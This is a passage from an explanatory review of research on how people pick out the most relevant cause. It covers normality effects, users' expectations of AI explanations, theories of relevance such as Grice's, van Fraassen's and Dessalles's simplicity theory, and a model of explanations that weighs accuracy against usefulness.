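- If the lamp needs both switches, the rare one scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the common one scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.
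- If either switch is enough, the rare one scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the common one scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

The formula also fits Alex's coin. The coin scores about 0.99 when the dice roll is likely and 0.51 when the roll is unlikely. If either the coin or the roll is enough on its own, the coin scores 0.5 in both cases.

Gravity also gets a low score. Nobody imagines it absent, so the necessity term is zero and the score is just gravity's sufficiency, which is the small probability that a rock hits the bottle. The throw scores 1 because it was necessary and, since gravity was certain to be present, also sufficient.

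If we extend the measure to more than two causes, it can distinguish Jack's omission from the Queen's. The plant dies only if nobody waters it. Not watering it is normal for the Queen, so her score is roughly the chance that everyone else also fails to water it. That chance is low if we expect Jack to keep his promise. Jack's omission scores close to 1, because nobody else was going to water the plant. This result depends on counting a kept promise as normal.

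The formula implies that when both causes are needed, making one abnormal should raise its score more if the other is abnormal too, which is less obvious from the stories. Lowering P(C) from 0.8 to 0.2 raises C's score from 0.84 to 0.96 if P(A) is 0.8, but from 0.36 to 0.84 if P(A) is 0.2. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues tested the sampling account in such cases in *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*. In *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022), they reported strong evidence for the predicted interaction from 1,000 participants who judged moral violations and 3,000 who judged malfunctions.

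Icard and colleagues did not directly test the assumption that people imagine alternatives at random, and they point out that the formula could be right even if the assumption is false.

### A rival formula

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and judge how strongly the cause and the outcome go together across them, rather than considering necessity and sufficiency separately. In simple situations, this strength is the correlation between cause and outcome.

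The imagined situations stay close to what really happened. For each factor, people keep its actual value with some probability s and otherwise draw a new value according to how likely each value is. An s of 0.73 fitted the new experiments best. With the two switches, both formulas give the same order even if we ignore the actual values by setting s to 0.

| | Icard and colleagues | Quillien and Lucas, s = 0 |
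|---|---|---|
| Both needed: rare switch | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Both needed: common switch | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Either enough: rare switch | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Either enough: common switch | 0.80 | 0.87 |

To tell the formulas apart, Quillien and Lucas needed situations with more than two causes. In one game, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three colored balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is colored, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four colored balls. Three would have been enough, so no single draw was necessary, and the Icard formula therefore gives the likely draws higher ratings. The correlation formula gives the unlikely draws higher ratings, because players usually succeed at the likely draws and so winning correlates more with success at the unlikely ones. The 37 participants' ratings fit the correlation formula, averaging 6.45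 out of 9 for the unlikely draws and 5.35 for the likely ones.

In a game with three urns, the chances of drawing a colored ball were 5%, 50% and 95%, and the player needed two colored balls to win. When the player drew one from all three urns, participants gave the 50% urn the highest rating (6.52) and the 95% urn the lowest (5.12). So people don't always prefer the most or the least likely cause. When the player missed only at the 95% urn and still won, participants rated the 5% urn (7.65) above the 50% urn (6.36). The rules and probabilities were the same in both versions, which supports the idea that people imagine alternatives close to what happened.

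The Icard formula predicted that people would choose the 95% urn when the player drew three colored balls, but people rated that urn last. It did better in another experiment, where its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ratings, against 0.80 for its rival, though there were only five averages. Quillien and Lucas acknowledge that they tested just one way of calculating necessity and sufficiency. Their own formula has the better record so far, but someone building a relevance filter for two competing causes could use either.

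Both formulas also go beyond counterfactual dependence by distinguishing between causes that were each necessary for the outcome. In a case from *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter prevents Jack from catching it. Both actions were necessary for the spill, but most people think Mike caused it more than Peter did. Quillien and Lucas explain such judgments by the low correlation between the outcome and an action like Peter's. If Mike hadn't knocked the bottle over, for instance, it would have made no difference whether Peter got in Jack's way.

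The formulas rank causes that someone has already thought of, so a program that computes these scores still needs a shortlist of possible causes. Quillien and Lucas doubt that people wondering why their plants died ever imagine the Pope watering them, but they leave open how people decide which variables to consider.

### What does "normal" mean?

In this research, "normal" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. A sunny winter in Oregon is statistically abnormal. A police force that denies suspects their rights violates a norm about how police should act, even if it does so every day. Some researchers also include norms of proper functioning, which a faulty machine part violates. It is not obvious that a single measure of normality should combine all of these.

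Expectations about what people usually do can conflict with expectations about what they are allowed to do. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) changed the pen story so that assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always did. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. A filter that ranked causes only by rarity would have picked the assistant. People's moral views also matter. In a study of abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral judgments also made opposing judgments about what the person performing the act had caused.

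Icard and colleagues defend a single notion of normality because both kinds of norm produce the same pattern, including the reversal when either cause is enough. When people imagine how a situation could have gone differently, they also tend to think of possibilities that are common or morally good. Bear and Knobe (2017) found a similar mixture in the everyday use of the word "normal". When they asked people about the normal amount of television to watch in a day, the answers fell between the average amount and the ideal one. Icard and colleagues admit that they don't know how people combine the two kinds of norm.

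Their critics doubt that normality is what matters. Some think that a wish to blame someone distorts people's judgments, or that participants take "caused" to mean something like "was responsible for". *Following the FAD* reports that people's answers to variations on a simple scenario don't fit two theories that add normality to structural causal models, and suggests a repair that draws on responsibility. Blame doesn't easily explain the reversal, because the person who broke the rule is surely more blameworthy and yet gets a lower causal rating. But blame may still play some part. In one of the stories by Icard and colleagues, rule-breaking led to a good outcome, and it raised the causal rating less than in the others.

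People may also be responding to what the agents knew. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, pointed out that experiments on unusual actions often neglect this. If one person always does something and another rarely does, the second can foresee what will happen when both do it. In later experiments (2021), Kirfel and Lagnado found that people rated the two equally when the unusual agent could foresee no more than the other. This can't be the whole explanation, since people also distinguish likely from unlikely draws in games of chance, where nobody foresees anything.

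As Woodward argues, moral norms can affect which cause people pick without making causation itself a matter of opinion. The rules about who was allowed to take pens don't change whether the problem would have arisen without the professor. The practical difficulty in designing a filter is that somebody has to decide whose rules it should use, whereas frequencies can come from data.

### What users of an AI system expected

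When an AI system gives an unexpected output, the output the person expected is an obvious contrast. Riveiro and Thill tested whether explanations should use that contrast. They showed 181 participants the outputs of a text classifier, each with either a factual explanation of why the system chose that class or a counterfactual explanation of why it chose that class instead of another. They predicted that factual explanations would suit expected outputs and counterfactual explanations would suit unexpected ones.

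Only the first prediction held up. When the output was unexpected, neither kind of explanation seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain some of what people needed. In a follow-up, *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill asked people which explanation they would want. Most wanted none if the output was what they expected. If it wasn't, their answers varied more, and those who answered in their own words slightly favored an account of the system's inner workings. Perhaps an unexpected output makes people suspect a fault, so they want to know about the system as well as the text.

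Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) had more success with contrasts in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests on the inputs, and the usual explanation lists the tests that the case passed. Maruf and colleagues added the reason someone might have expected a different output. For example, children who already have good childcare are much more likely to go on a childcare center's waiting list than to get priority admission (54% against 11%). If the tree gave such a child priority, the explanation began with these odds and then listed the facts that led to the decision, such as the parents' difficult employment.

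The 83 participants guessed each outcome, saw the tree's prediction and compared the two explanations. Some judged childcare applications, while others judged whether customers would leave a telephone company. In the telephone task, participants rated the two explanations about equally when their guess matched the prediction. When it didn't, they found the contrastive explanation more complete (3.35 against 2.72 out of 5) and were more willing to act on it (3.25 against 2.83).

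In the childcare task, people preferred the contrastive explanation whether or not they had guessed right. It scored 3.61 in both cases for helping them understand the system's reasoning, while the plain explanation scored 3.20 when they had guessed right and 2.66 when they had guessed wrong. Participants who had guessed right complained more about irrelevant, misleading or contradictory information in the contrastive version. That version was about twice as long as the plain one, so length may account for some of these differences.

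Surprise about the outcome seems to have mattered more than surprise about the inputs. Some explanations covered cases where the outcome was likely but an input that usually matters had played no part. Participants preferred these explanations 22 times and the plain version 26 times.

Users' expectations can also help them catch a system's mistakes. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants along with a system's scores for them. Three of the scores were 40% too low. People trusted the system less when it gave inaccurate scores, because those scores violated their expectations. People who received explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores, although the researchers had hoped that explanations would make the violations more noticeable. So a system that has information about what its user expected should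 not be designed to assume that the expectation is wrong.

### How could a system learn what a user expected?

The simplest way to find out what someone expects is to ask. The participants in the study by Maruf and colleagues guessed the outcome before they saw it, and a real system could ask for a guess too. But this takes time, and some people have no expectation until someone asks for one. Maruf and colleagues let participants answer that they couldn't decide and counted this as a disagreement with the prediction, so their "unexpected" cases include some people who had no particular expectation.

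Users can also state the contrast afterwards. In a second experiment, Maruf and colleagues offered 89 participants a list of follow-up questions about predictions of heart disease, including why the system had not given a different prediction. Participants who wanted to understand the system's reasoning ranked that question third. They most often wanted to know which changes would have led to the different prediction, which is also a question about a contrast.

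A system can instead use the data to guess what people would expect, as Maruf and colleagues did. They compared how common each outcome was among cases that shared a given fact with how common it was overall, and looked for facts that pointed away from the decision tree's prediction or that the tree had ignored. This requires nothing from the user, but it found at least one potential surprise in 78% of the childcare test cases and in all of the telephone ones. Maruf and colleagues don't claim that their participants actually had these expectations.

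Other researchers want to model the individual user. The thesis *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* presents interfaces that ask users about their beliefs during a conversation. Riveiro (2024) described plans to predict people's expectations while they play a card game with a robot, and to infer from their eye movements which alternative outcome they have in mind. Riveiro also leads XPECT, a project on how to model people's expectations and fit explanations to them, with clinicians and teachers as test users (Jönköping University, *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*). Experts like these may be easier to model than the general public, because their training gives them similar ideas of what a normal case looks like.

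## What do theories of relevance add to causation?

Knowing how normal a cause was isn't enough to decide whether to mention it, because the same fact can answer one question well and another poorly. In *Qualifying Causes as Pertinent*, Sileno and Dessalles (2018) told people a story about a boy, Johnny, who ate jam that his mother had put in the larder. When the question was why half a pot of jam was gone, participants rated the answer "because mother has put the pot in the larder" 0.7 out of 5 on average. When the question was why Johnny went into the larder, the same answer averaged 3.7.

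Theories of relevance are attempts to explain what makes a true statement worth making to a particular listener. The older ones, from philosophy and linguistics, mostly leave it to the reader to judge how relevant a statement is. Jean-Louis Dessalles's simplicity theory includes a formula for measuring relevance.

### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a cooperative conversation follow four maxims. What they say should be true or probably true (quality), informative (quantity), relevant (relation) and clear (manner). Denis Hilton, who had helped develop the abnormal conditions focus model, applied the maxims to causal explanation in 1990. *A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) illustrates them with the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger about 70 seconds after lift-off.

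Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why the shuttle exploded and hears that the launch took place in cold weather. They can't see how the cold matters unless they know that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that rubber stiffens in the cold. Someone who already knows about the cold would learn more from hearing about the seals. Calling the seals "O-rings" helps only people who know the term. Even the maxim of quality requires more than a true sentence. One early theory was that ice blown onto the shuttle by the lift-off had punctured its skin. Anyone who cited the cold with that theory in mind gave a false explanation, although the cold did contribute to the disaster.

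Hilton separates finding the most probable cause from "tuning" the explanation to the question. The same account of what happened provides a good answer for someone asking about the shuttle's design (the faulty seals) and for someone asking about the decision to launch (the cold).

In experiments, Hilton found that people judge an explanation's truth and relevance separately. Participants read that a hammer hit a watch and the watch broke. When they then learned that this was a routine factory test, they still believed that the blow broke the watch, but they found it a less informative, less relevant and generally worse explanation. A fault in the glass would be a better one. In another case, a man blamed his lung cancer on the factory where he worked, which had nine times the cancer rate of comparable industries. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in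 his family, they also doubted that his explanation was true.

A relevance filter should change which causes we mention without changing which facts we count as causes, as in the watch case. Hilton points out that the faulty seals do not explain why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, but engineers who concluded from this that the seals were not a cause would see no reason to redesign them.

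Background conditions can also become worth mentioning as the listener learns more. If John stops at a restaurant, people prefer "he was hungry" to "he had money in his pocket" as an explanation. Hilton and a colleague found that the money seemed more informative and relevant once participants knew John was hungry.

But speakers may not always adapt to what their listeners know. *Attribution in conversational context*, a set of experiments on mutual knowledge, reports that people who closely monitor how they come across were no more likely than anyone else to fit their explanations to what the other person knew, and perhaps less likely.

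Grice's maxims are better for diagnosing a bad answer than for ranking a long list of causes. The maxim of relation only requires speakers to be relevant. The maxims can also conflict: "something about the booster rocket" is more likely to be true than "a seal in the left-hand booster burned through", but it is less informative, and the maxims don't specify how much certainty to give up for more detail. Hilton left that trade-off as a question for research.

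### Van Fraassen's relevance relation

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made relevance part of the question itself. For van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and three things determine which question someone is asking:

- the **topic** P, which is the fact to be explained
- the **contrast class** X, a set of alternatives that includes the topic
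- the **relevance relation** R, which determines what kind of reason the person wants

The wording of a why-question does not by itself settle the relevance relation R. Suppose someone asks why an electrical conductor in a power station is warped. They may want to know which events led to the warping, such as human error or moisture in a switch. If they already know these, they may want a standing condition, such as the strength of a magnetic field. Or they may wrongly suppose that the warping has a purpose and want to know what it is.

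Someone who answers "because A" claims that P and A are true and that the other members of X are false. The word "because" adds only that A is relevant, which means that A bears the relation R to P and X. For example, gravity is a standing condition, so it is relevant if someone asking why the bottle broke wants to know about standing conditions, but not if they want to know about the events leading up to the break.

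Van Fraassen used this flexibility to deal with a puzzle about direction. The height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but the shadow's length does not normally explain the tower's height, although we can calculate either from the other. In his story, a servant says that the tower's owner once killed a woman he loved, and vowed that at every sunset the tower's shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love. In that context, the length of the shadow explains why the tower is so high.

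Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that the formal definition places no limits on R. In Salmon and Kitcher (1997), *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, a reprint of their 1987 paper, they call the result an "anything goes" theory of explanation. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe Kitcher and Salmon's main example. Someone asks why President Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, rather than another day that year, and R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets that day then counts as a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon argued that for any two true statements, there is some context in which the first is the only explanation of the second.

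Lloyd and Anderson reply that this misreads van Fraassen, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that a factor can be relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that the context then selects from the scientifically relevant factors. Accepted science does not include astral influence, so he too would reject the question about Kennedy. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also thinks the objection misunderstands the role of context.

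This reply rules out the stars but not gravity, which is part of physics. When all the candidates are real causes, only the context can select among them, and van Fraassen gives no procedure for working out the relevance relation R from a context. A system that explains itself could record the topic, the contrast and the kind of reason its user wants, but it would need a method from outside his theory to find out what kind of reason that is.

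Van Fraassen also suggested, with less confidence, ways to compare relevant answers. We can ask how probable an answer is, how strongly it favors the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. For example, a university might admit women at a lower rate than men only because women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected Janet until we learn that she applied to the history department. Once we know her department, her sex no longer affects the probability that she was rejected. Van Fraassen had no formula for combining these criteria and doubted that a single score would be worth having.

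### Effect against effort

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson wanted to ground relevance in how people process information. In their theory, summarized in *Pragmatics and time* (Wilson and Sperber, 1998), a statement is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A statement can strengthen a belief, contradict and remove one, or combine with existing beliefs to yield a conclusion that neither would support alone. The effort depends on how the speaker phrases the statement and on how much memory and imagination the listener needs to make sense of it.

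The theory handles the easy cases well. Telling an adult that there was gravity changes none of their beliefs, so even a little effort spent understanding it is wasted. The theory also helps explain why people infer causal links that a speaker doesn't state. Wilson and Sperber give the example "I got caught. My best friend betrayed me." Listeners take the betrayal to be the cause, although the speaker mentions it second and never says "because".

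Relevance theory ranks two answers clearly only when one does better on effect or effort and no worse on the other. *Relevance theory* (2004) qualifies its rule about effort with "other things being equal". A full account of how cracks spread through glass would change a listener's beliefs more than "Suzy threw a rock" would, but it would also take much more effort to follow. To choose between these answers, we would have to measure effect and effort on a common scale.

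The linguist Stephen Levinson (1989) raised a related objection in *A review of Relevance*, where he called Sperber and Wilson's book bold and highly controversial. As Sileno and Dessalles report it, the theory's predictions depend on notions like effort and accessibility that the theory does not define. People who already know which interpretation is right may then simply declare it the easiest. Sileno and Dessalles therefore had no way to compute the theory's predictions and left it out of their comparison.

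### Simplicity theory

Simplicity theory measures relevance in bits. It builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Dessalles (2011), in *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, applies this idea to a situation s in two ways. Its generation complexity, Cw(s), is the length of the shortest set of instructions that would make the world produce s, given how the observer thinks the world works. Its description complexity, Cd(s), is the length of the shortest description that lets the observer pick out s from everything else. The unexpectedness of s is the difference:

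U(s) = Cw(s) − Cd(s)

A situation is relevant if U is positive, meaning it is simpler to describe than to produce. Suppose a lottery draws six numbers between 1 and 49. Each number takes log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits, to generate, so any draw takes about 34 bits. A typical draw takes about as many bits to describe, so U is near zero. But 1–2–3–4–5–6 has a very short description, so U is large and people would be amazed. Likewise, white noise is boring even though it is impossible to predict, because it is as hard to describe as to generate.

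U can also be negative, as in Dessalles's example of a 40-year-old woman who died last week in a distant place. Picking one week out of 40 years takes about 11 bits, while picking one woman out of 7 billion people takes about 33, so U is −22. The news becomes relevant if she lived nearby or was famous, because she is then much easier to single out.

Dessalles contrasts this definition with theories that base relevance on what a listener can infer. On his website *SimplicityTheory*, he recalls telling his family in 2015 that their next-door neighbor had an electric car, which they found relevant. Dessalles doubts that this was because they could infer that the neighbor cared about the environment. About a quarter of the town was ready to vote for Green parties, so that inference gave them at most two bits of information. But electric cars were rare, and one's closest neighbor takes very little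 to describe.

An explanation is relevant in a different way, because it makes an event less unexpected. If the neighbor works for a company that makes electric cars, it is no longer surprising that he has one. Dessalles calls this second-order relevance. Information t is relevant in this way to an event s if U(s | t), the unexpectedness of s once t is known, is lower than U(s). This fits the idea that people ask why when something surprises them.

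Sileno and Dessalles turn this into a score for causes. They leave description complexity aside and compare how hard the event e was to produce with how hard it was once the cause c had occurred:

relevance of c for e = Cw(e) − Cw(e | c)

In the example of the speaker who got caught, suppose that getting caught would have required an unlikely series of events that takes 10 bits to specify. Once the listener knows that the speaker's best friend betrayed them, only 2 more bits are needed. The betrayal therefore scores 10 − 2 = 8.

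Gravity scores 0. Dessalles assigns zero generation complexity to anything that already belongs to the world as the observer knows it. The listener had already assumed gravity in reaching the figure of 10 bits, so mentioning it leaves the figure unchanged (10 − 10 = 0). Mentioning the betrayal would also score 0 if the listener already knew about it, because the figure for getting caught would then have been only 2 bits from the start.

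We can translate the score into probabilities by assigning −log₂ p bits to an event of probability p. Getting caught then had a probability of about 1 in 1,000 before the listener knew of the betrayal and 1 in 4 afterwards. *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming* (2023) goes further and treats Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, as a special case of unexpectedness. The experiment on Johnny and the jam was partly meant to test whether counting bits adds anything to ordinary probability.

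### The boy and the jam pot

Sileno and Dessalles adapted their story from a legal example about a child who obeys only the letter of a rule. Johnny, a seven-year-old who craves sweet things, eats half a pot of jam in the larder. His mother forbids him to enter it without permission, so he hooks the pot from outside with a broom. Later he stands at the door, laughing and saying that he may not go in, while the cat eats the salmon inside. Then his parents go out without telling the babysitter about dinner. Supper is late, and Johnny, who is hungry, gets her permission to enter the larder and feasts on jam.

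The 102 participants took part online, rating three to six possible answers to each of eight why-questions on a scale from irrelevant (counted as 0) to highly relevant (5). They were told to treat each answer as if it were the only one given.

| Why did this happen? | Highest average rating | Lowest average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Half a pot of jam is gone | Johnny ate it (4.5) | His mother put the pot in the larder (0.7) |
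| Johnny ate the jam | His gluttony (4.5) | Johnny ate it; his mother put the pot in the larder (both 1.1) |
| Johnny went into the larder | He wanted to eat the jam (3.8) | His gluttony (3.1) |
| Johnny used the broom | He wanted the pot; his mother had forbidden him to enter (both 4.4) | Gravity (0.7) |
| The cat ate the salmon | It was hungry (4.1) | His mother put the salmon in the larder (2.4) |
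| The same, once Johnny's laughter is known | It was hungry (4.0) | Johnny made fun of his mother (0.5) |
| Johnny entered the larder again | The babysitter gave permission (4.2) | His parents forgot to mention dinner (2.3) |
| Johnny feasted on jam | His gluttony (4.2) | The babysitter gave permission (1.8) |

Sileno and Dessalles then drew a causal model of each part of the story. Every answer passed both the but-for test and a stricter test by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, which uses structural equations to check for an active causal route from the cause to the outcome. These tests therefore could not distinguish the mother's prohibition from gravity, although participants rated the prohibition 4.4 and gravity 0.7.

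That result does not depend on simplicity theory, and the gap is too large to be due to a few unusual participants. But most participants were European researchers whom Sileno and Dessalles recruited through social networks, and all the participants judged the same short story. They also disagreed considerably about some answers. Ratings of "Johnny ate it" as a reason why he ate the jam had a standard deviation of 1.8, although that answer adds no information.

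### How the measures compared

To test probability measures, Sileno and Dessalles turned the models into Bayesian networks, which represent the dependencies between events as probabilities. They had to choose the probabilities themselves. They scored each answer C to a question about an event E in several ways, including the likelihood (the probability of E given C), the likelihood multiplied by the probability of C, and the logarithm of the ratio of E's probability with C to its probability without C.

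The table gives the results for the broom question. The values in the last column come from converting the probabilities in their network into bits and substituting them into their paper's symbolic expressions for simplicity theory. The paper itself gives no numerical values for that theory.

| Why did Johnny use the broom? | Average rating | Likelihood | Likelihood × probability of C | Log ratio | Simplicity score (bits) |
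|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted to take the pot | 4.4 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 3.69 | over 3 |
| His mother forbade him to enter | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| His gluttony | 3.1 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| His mother put the pot in the larder | 2.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| The broom was in the house | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.2 |
| Gravity | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | undefined | 0 |

Multiplying by the probability of the cause makes gravity the best answer, because gravity was certain. The log ratio is undefined for gravity, because it requires the probability of using the broom without gravity, a case the network does not allow. The log ratio also ranks the presence of the broom second, while participants ranked it second to last.

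None of the probability measures fully matched the ratings across the eight questions. The likelihood and the log ratio came closest, often ranking the top-rated answer first but getting the order of the others wrong. All the measures failed on "Johnny ate it" as a reason why Johnny ate the jam. The likelihood gives this answer a perfect score of 1 because it repeats the fact it is meant to explain. Sileno and Dessalles acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong probabilities or dependencies, and they found it hard to tell from the networks what to correct.

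Sileno and Dessalles concluded that simplicity theory matched the ratings well, with fewer assumptions and less computation. For the broom question, it ranks wanting the pot first and the broom and gravity last, whatever the exact numbers, as long as the broom's presence was unremarkable. But the mother's prohibition ranks second only if it was complex enough to generate. They suggest it was, since it may have depended on Johnny's gluttony. With the probability of 0.6 they gave it in the network, it would rank fourth.

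The question about the cat and the salmon also depends on such choices. The expressions give Johnny's mockery of his mother a lower score than the cat's hunger only if the mockery was simpler to generate. In the network, the mockery has a probability of 0.1 and the hunger 0.2, which convert to 3.3 and 2.3 bits and would make the mockery the better answer. Participants, however, rated the mockery 0.5 and the hunger 4.0.

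The last two questions are a bigger problem for simplicity theory, because no choice of numbers can fit both. The theory gives the same expressions for why Johnny entered the larder and why he feasted on jam, but participants preferred hunger to gluttony for the first (3.8 against 2.9) and gluttony to hunger for the second (4.2 against 3.6). Sileno and Dessalles note that these results require opposite conditions. They suggest that description complexity, which their test left out, could account for the difference, because people associate feasting on jam with gluttony. They may be right, but they did not measure these associations. Until someone does, their suggestion is open to the same objection as Sperber and Wilson's "effort".

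Sileno and Dessalles give the answer "Johnny ate it" a score of 0 and count that as a success. But nothing makes an event easier to produce than the event itself, so their formula, taken literally, seems to give this answer the highest possible score. They don't explain how they get 0. A working filter would probably need a separate rule against answers that repeat the question.

If complexities are just probabilities converted into bits, the score is the logarithm of how many times likelier c makes e. All the answers to one question concern the same e, so the score ranks them in the same order as the likelihood does. Any advantage of simplicity theory must therefore come from how it calculates complexity. Sileno and Dessalles count only the simplest path to the event, while a Bayesian network adds up all the ways it could have happened. Their method can also compare symbolic expressions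 without assigning a number to everything.

People shift to preferring normal causes when either cause is enough, but counting only the simplest path does not reproduce this shift. Suppose the lamp has a rare switch (probability 0.2) and a common switch (0.8), and both are on. If the lamp needs both, the rare switch scores 2.3 bits and the common one 0.3, which agrees with people's preference for abnormal causes. If either is enough, the simplest way to light the lamp is the common switch, which takes 0.3 bits. Knowing that one switch is on, whichever it is, reduces this to zero, so both switches score 0.3, whereas people favor the common one.

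Dessalles answers the objection that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general by using a resource-limited version, which is computable. He concedes that relevance also depends on emotion, since losing ten euros matters less than losing a life, and he had not worked out how to combine emotion with unexpectedness. In 2011 he also acknowledged that his theory would benefit from a formal account of how an observer generates and describes situations. Without one, two modelers can assign different complexities to the same event even if neither makes a mistake.

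Sileno and Dessalles built all their models by hand and had no rule for choosing each model's central action. They hope to automate this by treating a model as a set of pertinent answers to a series of why-questions. But such a program would need to identify pertinent answers before it had a model from which to calculate pertinence.

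## Does relevance depend on what the listener can do?

Simplicity theory scores a cause by how much less surprising it makes an event, whatever the listener plans to do with the answer. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where those plans matter. A car often fails to start, and its owner, who will sell it soon, wants to spend as little as possible on it. A friend finds two faults, worn spark plugs and a damaged timing belt. Either can stop the engine from starting and would cost about $300 to repair, but the plugs cause trouble often and the belt rarely. The owner takes the car to a mechanic, who asks why the engine failed. The complete answer includes both faults, but the owner should name only the plugs to get only the repair worth paying for.

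### A speaker who weighs accuracy against usefulness

Kirfel and colleagues describe this choice with a formula from a family of models in which speakers choose their words by imagining how the listener will respond. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) had already proposed that speakers try to maximize the listener's reward. Kirfel and colleagues combine that aim with accuracy. In a situation w, the probability that a speaker gives the answer u is

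P(u | w) ∝ exp(β × [λ × relevance(u) + (1 − λ) × accuracy(u)])

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing each answer's value by the sum of all the answers' values gives the probabilities. Relevance is the reward the listener can expect after hearing u, which is the reward for each possible action multiplied by the probability that the listener will take it, added up over all the actions. λ runs from 0 (the speaker cares only about accuracy) to 1 (only about relevance). β measures how reliably the speaker picks the answer with the highest total. When β is 0 the choice is random, and when it is high the speaker almost always picks the best answer.

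To test the formula, the researchers had 590 people play an imaginary game show in which two switches determined whether a team won or lost a point. A blue switch came on with probability 0.8 and an orange one with probability 0.2. The game varied in three ways:

- **Causal structure.** Either both switches had to be on for the outcome to happen, or one was enough.
- **Outcome.** The team either won a point or lost one.
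- **Intervention.** Before the next round, a player could set one switch by hand, shift its probability of coming on by 20 percentage points, or fix that probability at 90% (10% if the aim was to avoid losing a point).

This makes twelve conditions, and each participant saw two. Participants first chose which switch they would act on themselves. Then both switches came on, and a teammate who was about to act on one of them asked why the team had won or lost the point. The teammate knew the rules but not how likely each switch was to come on. Participants could cite the blue switch, cite the orange switch, or say both explanations were equally good.

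Suppose the team needs both switches on to win, and the teammate can set one by hand. If the participant cites the rare orange switch, the teammate turns it on, and the team wins with probability 0.8, the chance that the blue switch also comes on. If the participant cites the blue switch, the team wins with probability 0.2. The table gives the expected reward in all twelve conditions, with the rare switch first and the common one second.

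| What the outcome needed | The team's aim | Set by hand | Shift by 20 points | Fix at 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches | Win a point | **0.80** / 0.20 | **0.32** / 0.20 | **0.72** / 0.18 |
| Both switches | Avoid losing one | 1 / 1 | **1** / 0.88 | 0.92 / **0.98** |
| Either switch | Win a point | 1 / 1 | 0.88 / **1** | **0.98** / 0.92 |
| Either switch | Avoid losing one | 0.20 / **0.80** | 0.20 / **0.32** | 0.18 / **0.72** |

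The car belongs in the bottom row. People usually prefer to cite the abnormal cause when both causes are needed and the normal one when either is enough. Following this preference leads to the best advice in eight of these conditions, makes no difference in two, and leads to the wrong advice in the other two. In one of those two, both switches must be on for the team to lose a point, and the teammate can cut one switch's probability of being on to 10%. That lowers the probability by 70 percentage points for the common switch but only 10 for the rare one, so the common switch is the better one to cite. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that the usual preference arose because speakers want to give listeners information they can act on. Earlier experiments rarely specified what the listener wanted.

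To predict the answers, they gave "equally good" an accuracy of 1 and either single switch an accuracy of 0, because both switches were causes. The best-fitting values were β = 3.51 and λ = 0.84. In the first condition in the table, the rare switch gets a total of 0.84 × 0.8 = 0.67 and the common one 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.17. "Equally good" leaves the teammate to choose at random, which is worth 0.5, so its total is 0.84 × 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.58. The formula turns these totals into probabilities of 53%, 9% and 38%.

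Across all conditions, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's choices of explanation. The correlation was 0.61 for a version with relevance alone and 0.47 for one with accuracy alone. The typical error was 9 percentage points for the combined model and 13 and 14 for the others. The combined model has an extra parameter, so it should fit somewhat better in any case, but the improvement is large.

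In every condition, people chose "equally good" more often when explaining than when deciding which switch to act on themselves. Sometimes they chose it more often than the fitted formula predicts. When either switch could cost the team a point and the teammate could cut a probability to 10%, "equally good" was the most common answer, although the formula predicts about 40% for it and about 50% for the common switch. Kirfel and colleagues attribute such answers to a concern for accuracy. But people may also choose "equally good" when they haven't worked out what their teammate will do with the answer. Participants had also just decided which switch to act on, so they may have been thinking about interventions more than people normally do when asked why.

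### Does the best intervention match what people pick?

Some earlier results fit this idea less well. Woodward discusses an experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) with animated balls. Two balls roll toward a third, which goes through a gate only if both reach it, and a blocker may stop either one. When both balls were blocked, each block was enough to keep the third ball out. Someone who wanted a different result next time should deal with the block that happens more often, but participants had no preference between the two. Woodward points out that this would make sense if they wanted the same result again, since either block would produce it. But if we can attribute goals to people after seeing their answers, we can make the theory fit almost any result.

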